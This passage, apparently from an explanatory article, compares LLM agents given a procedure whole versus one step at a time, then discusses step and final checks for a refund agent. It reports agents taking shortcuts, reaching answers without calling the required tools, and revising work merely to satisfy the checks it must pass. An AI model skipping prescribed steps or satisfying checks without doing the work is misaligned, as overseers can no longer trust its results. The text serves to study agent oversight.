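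| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% | 97% | 78.6% | 79.0% | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92% | 99% | 84.8% | 82.0% | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 99% | 85.5% | 83.8% | −3.8 |

Every model followed the procedure more often when it got one step at a time, but only the smallest gave clearly more grounded answers. The three larger models got slightly fewer answers right overall. Each trial also cost two to three times as much. Schabert and Peters describe this as trading the agent's autonomy for predictability. An agent that can't see the later steps is easier to anticipate and audit, but it can't look ahead or notice a mistake in the procedure.

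The trade worked worst for some procedures with many branches, such as classifying videos, where grounded accuracy fell by an average of 21.6 points across the four models. Grounded accuracy rose by 39.8 points on detecting fake traffic, where agents given the whole procedure had often ignored it.

Shortcuts were most common in a procedure for verifying businesses. With the whole procedure in the prompt, 31 to 49% of each model's correct answers weren't grounded, meaning the model hadn't called enough of the tools. Kimi K2.5 got 71 of 90 cases right, but 34 of those answers weren't grounded. When it was taken through the procedure step by step, it got only 54 right, all of them grounded. Which result is better depends on why the shortcuts worked. If the model was exploiting patterns in the test cases, the shortcuts may fail on real businesses. If some of the tools were unnecessary, enforcing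 the procedure led to 17 fewer correct answers for little benefit.

Calling half of the right tools is a weak standard, and it ignores the order of the calls, their arguments and whether the agent used the results. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5 followed the procedure slightly less often when given one step at a time than when given the whole prompt. The server also moves to the next step based on the agent's own report. It controls the order of the work but doesn't verify that any step is done, so a shop would still need a gate at each step.

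Records of single steps did help locate faults, though. In a customer service procedure, agents given the instructions one step at a time initially scored 14 points lower than agents given the whole prompt. The records showed that the instructions led agents to escalate cases before considering whether those cases were already resolved. Reordering two steps reduced the gap to 4 points.

An agent can also follow every step and reliably get wrong answers. Schabert and Peters excluded a warehouse procedure because its barcode tool contradicted the correct answer in 62 of 150 cases. DeepSeek V3.2 got 45% of these tasks right when it followed the steps, and 57% when it had the whole procedure and relied on the input data instead of the tool. Comparing the results with known answers exposed the fault. Checking whether each step ran as prescribed would have missed it, as with the M.I.T. gateway.

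### Checking what passes between steps

In the run with two kettles, step 1 passed on an order number without any evidence that it was the right one. Zhuang and colleagues' harness addresses this kind of gap. Whenever a later step depends on an agent's output, such as a proposal or a piece of code, the harness runs two checks before passing it on:

1. A verifier compares the output with the evidence available at that point, such as the source paper or the execution logs, and lists unsupported or inconsistent statements.
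2. A reviewer gets the input to the current step and a description of what the next step needs, but not the output. It lists the information that the next step requires, and the harness then reports anything missing from the output.

If either list contains a problem, the agent revises its work, up to a fixed number of times. If problems remain, the harness stops, returns to an earlier state or asks for help.

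Hiding the output from the reviewer matters because people and models easily overlook what is missing. In the kettle example, a reviewer shown the agent's choice might just confirm that the order contained a kettle, while one that saw only the message and the customer's orders would probably ask which of the two kettles had broken.

The results so far are mixed. Eleven of 15 proposals passed on the first attempt, and all 15 passed after revision. The agent revised the other four in response to the same checks they then had to pass, so the final result shows that the agent could satisfy the checks but doesn't establish that the proposals were right. A later audit traced every sampled passage to its source, but the accepted proposals covered only 87% of the relevant blocks in the papers' method sections. Some of the missing blocks may not have mattered for the next step.

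The checks at the handoff from proposal to code were better at finding missing parts than at detecting that the agent had built the wrong thing. The measure of whether the code produced the observations needed to judge an experiment rose from 67% to 100%, but the measure of how well the code matched the proposal rose only from 50% to 52%. GLM-5.2 wrote the work and performed both checks in separate contexts, and Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that it may have the same blind spots in each role.

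### Which check catches which failure

The table assumes that each step has the checks proposed earlier and that a final check compares the resulting state with the customer's original message.

| Failure | Step checks | Final check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent approves a refund without opening the tickets, which are harmless | Catch it | Misses it |
| The agent is about to pay a second refund | Catch it before the payment | Finds it after the payment |
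| The update in step 5 triggers another payment | Miss it | Catches it |
| The customer also asked to cancel another order, and no step covers this | Miss it | Catches it |
| The message doesn't identify the broken kettle, and both checks accept the agent's choice | Miss it | Misses it |
| The agent and both checks count the 30 days from the wrong date | Miss it | Misses it |
| The customer dropped the kettle and says it arrived cracked | Miss it | Misses it |

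The shop therefore needs both kinds of check. The final check should use the customer's original message, because the agent's summary would repeat any mistake from step 1. It should also repeat the quick database queries from earlier steps, which would expose the extra payment. MewDesign's rule that a task can close only with current evidence for every required claim would cover the steps as well as the result.

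Resolving the last three failures requires information that neither the agent nor the checks have. For the first two of these, the shop can ask the customer and whoever wrote the policy. For the third, it has to decide how much it will pay on a customer's word.
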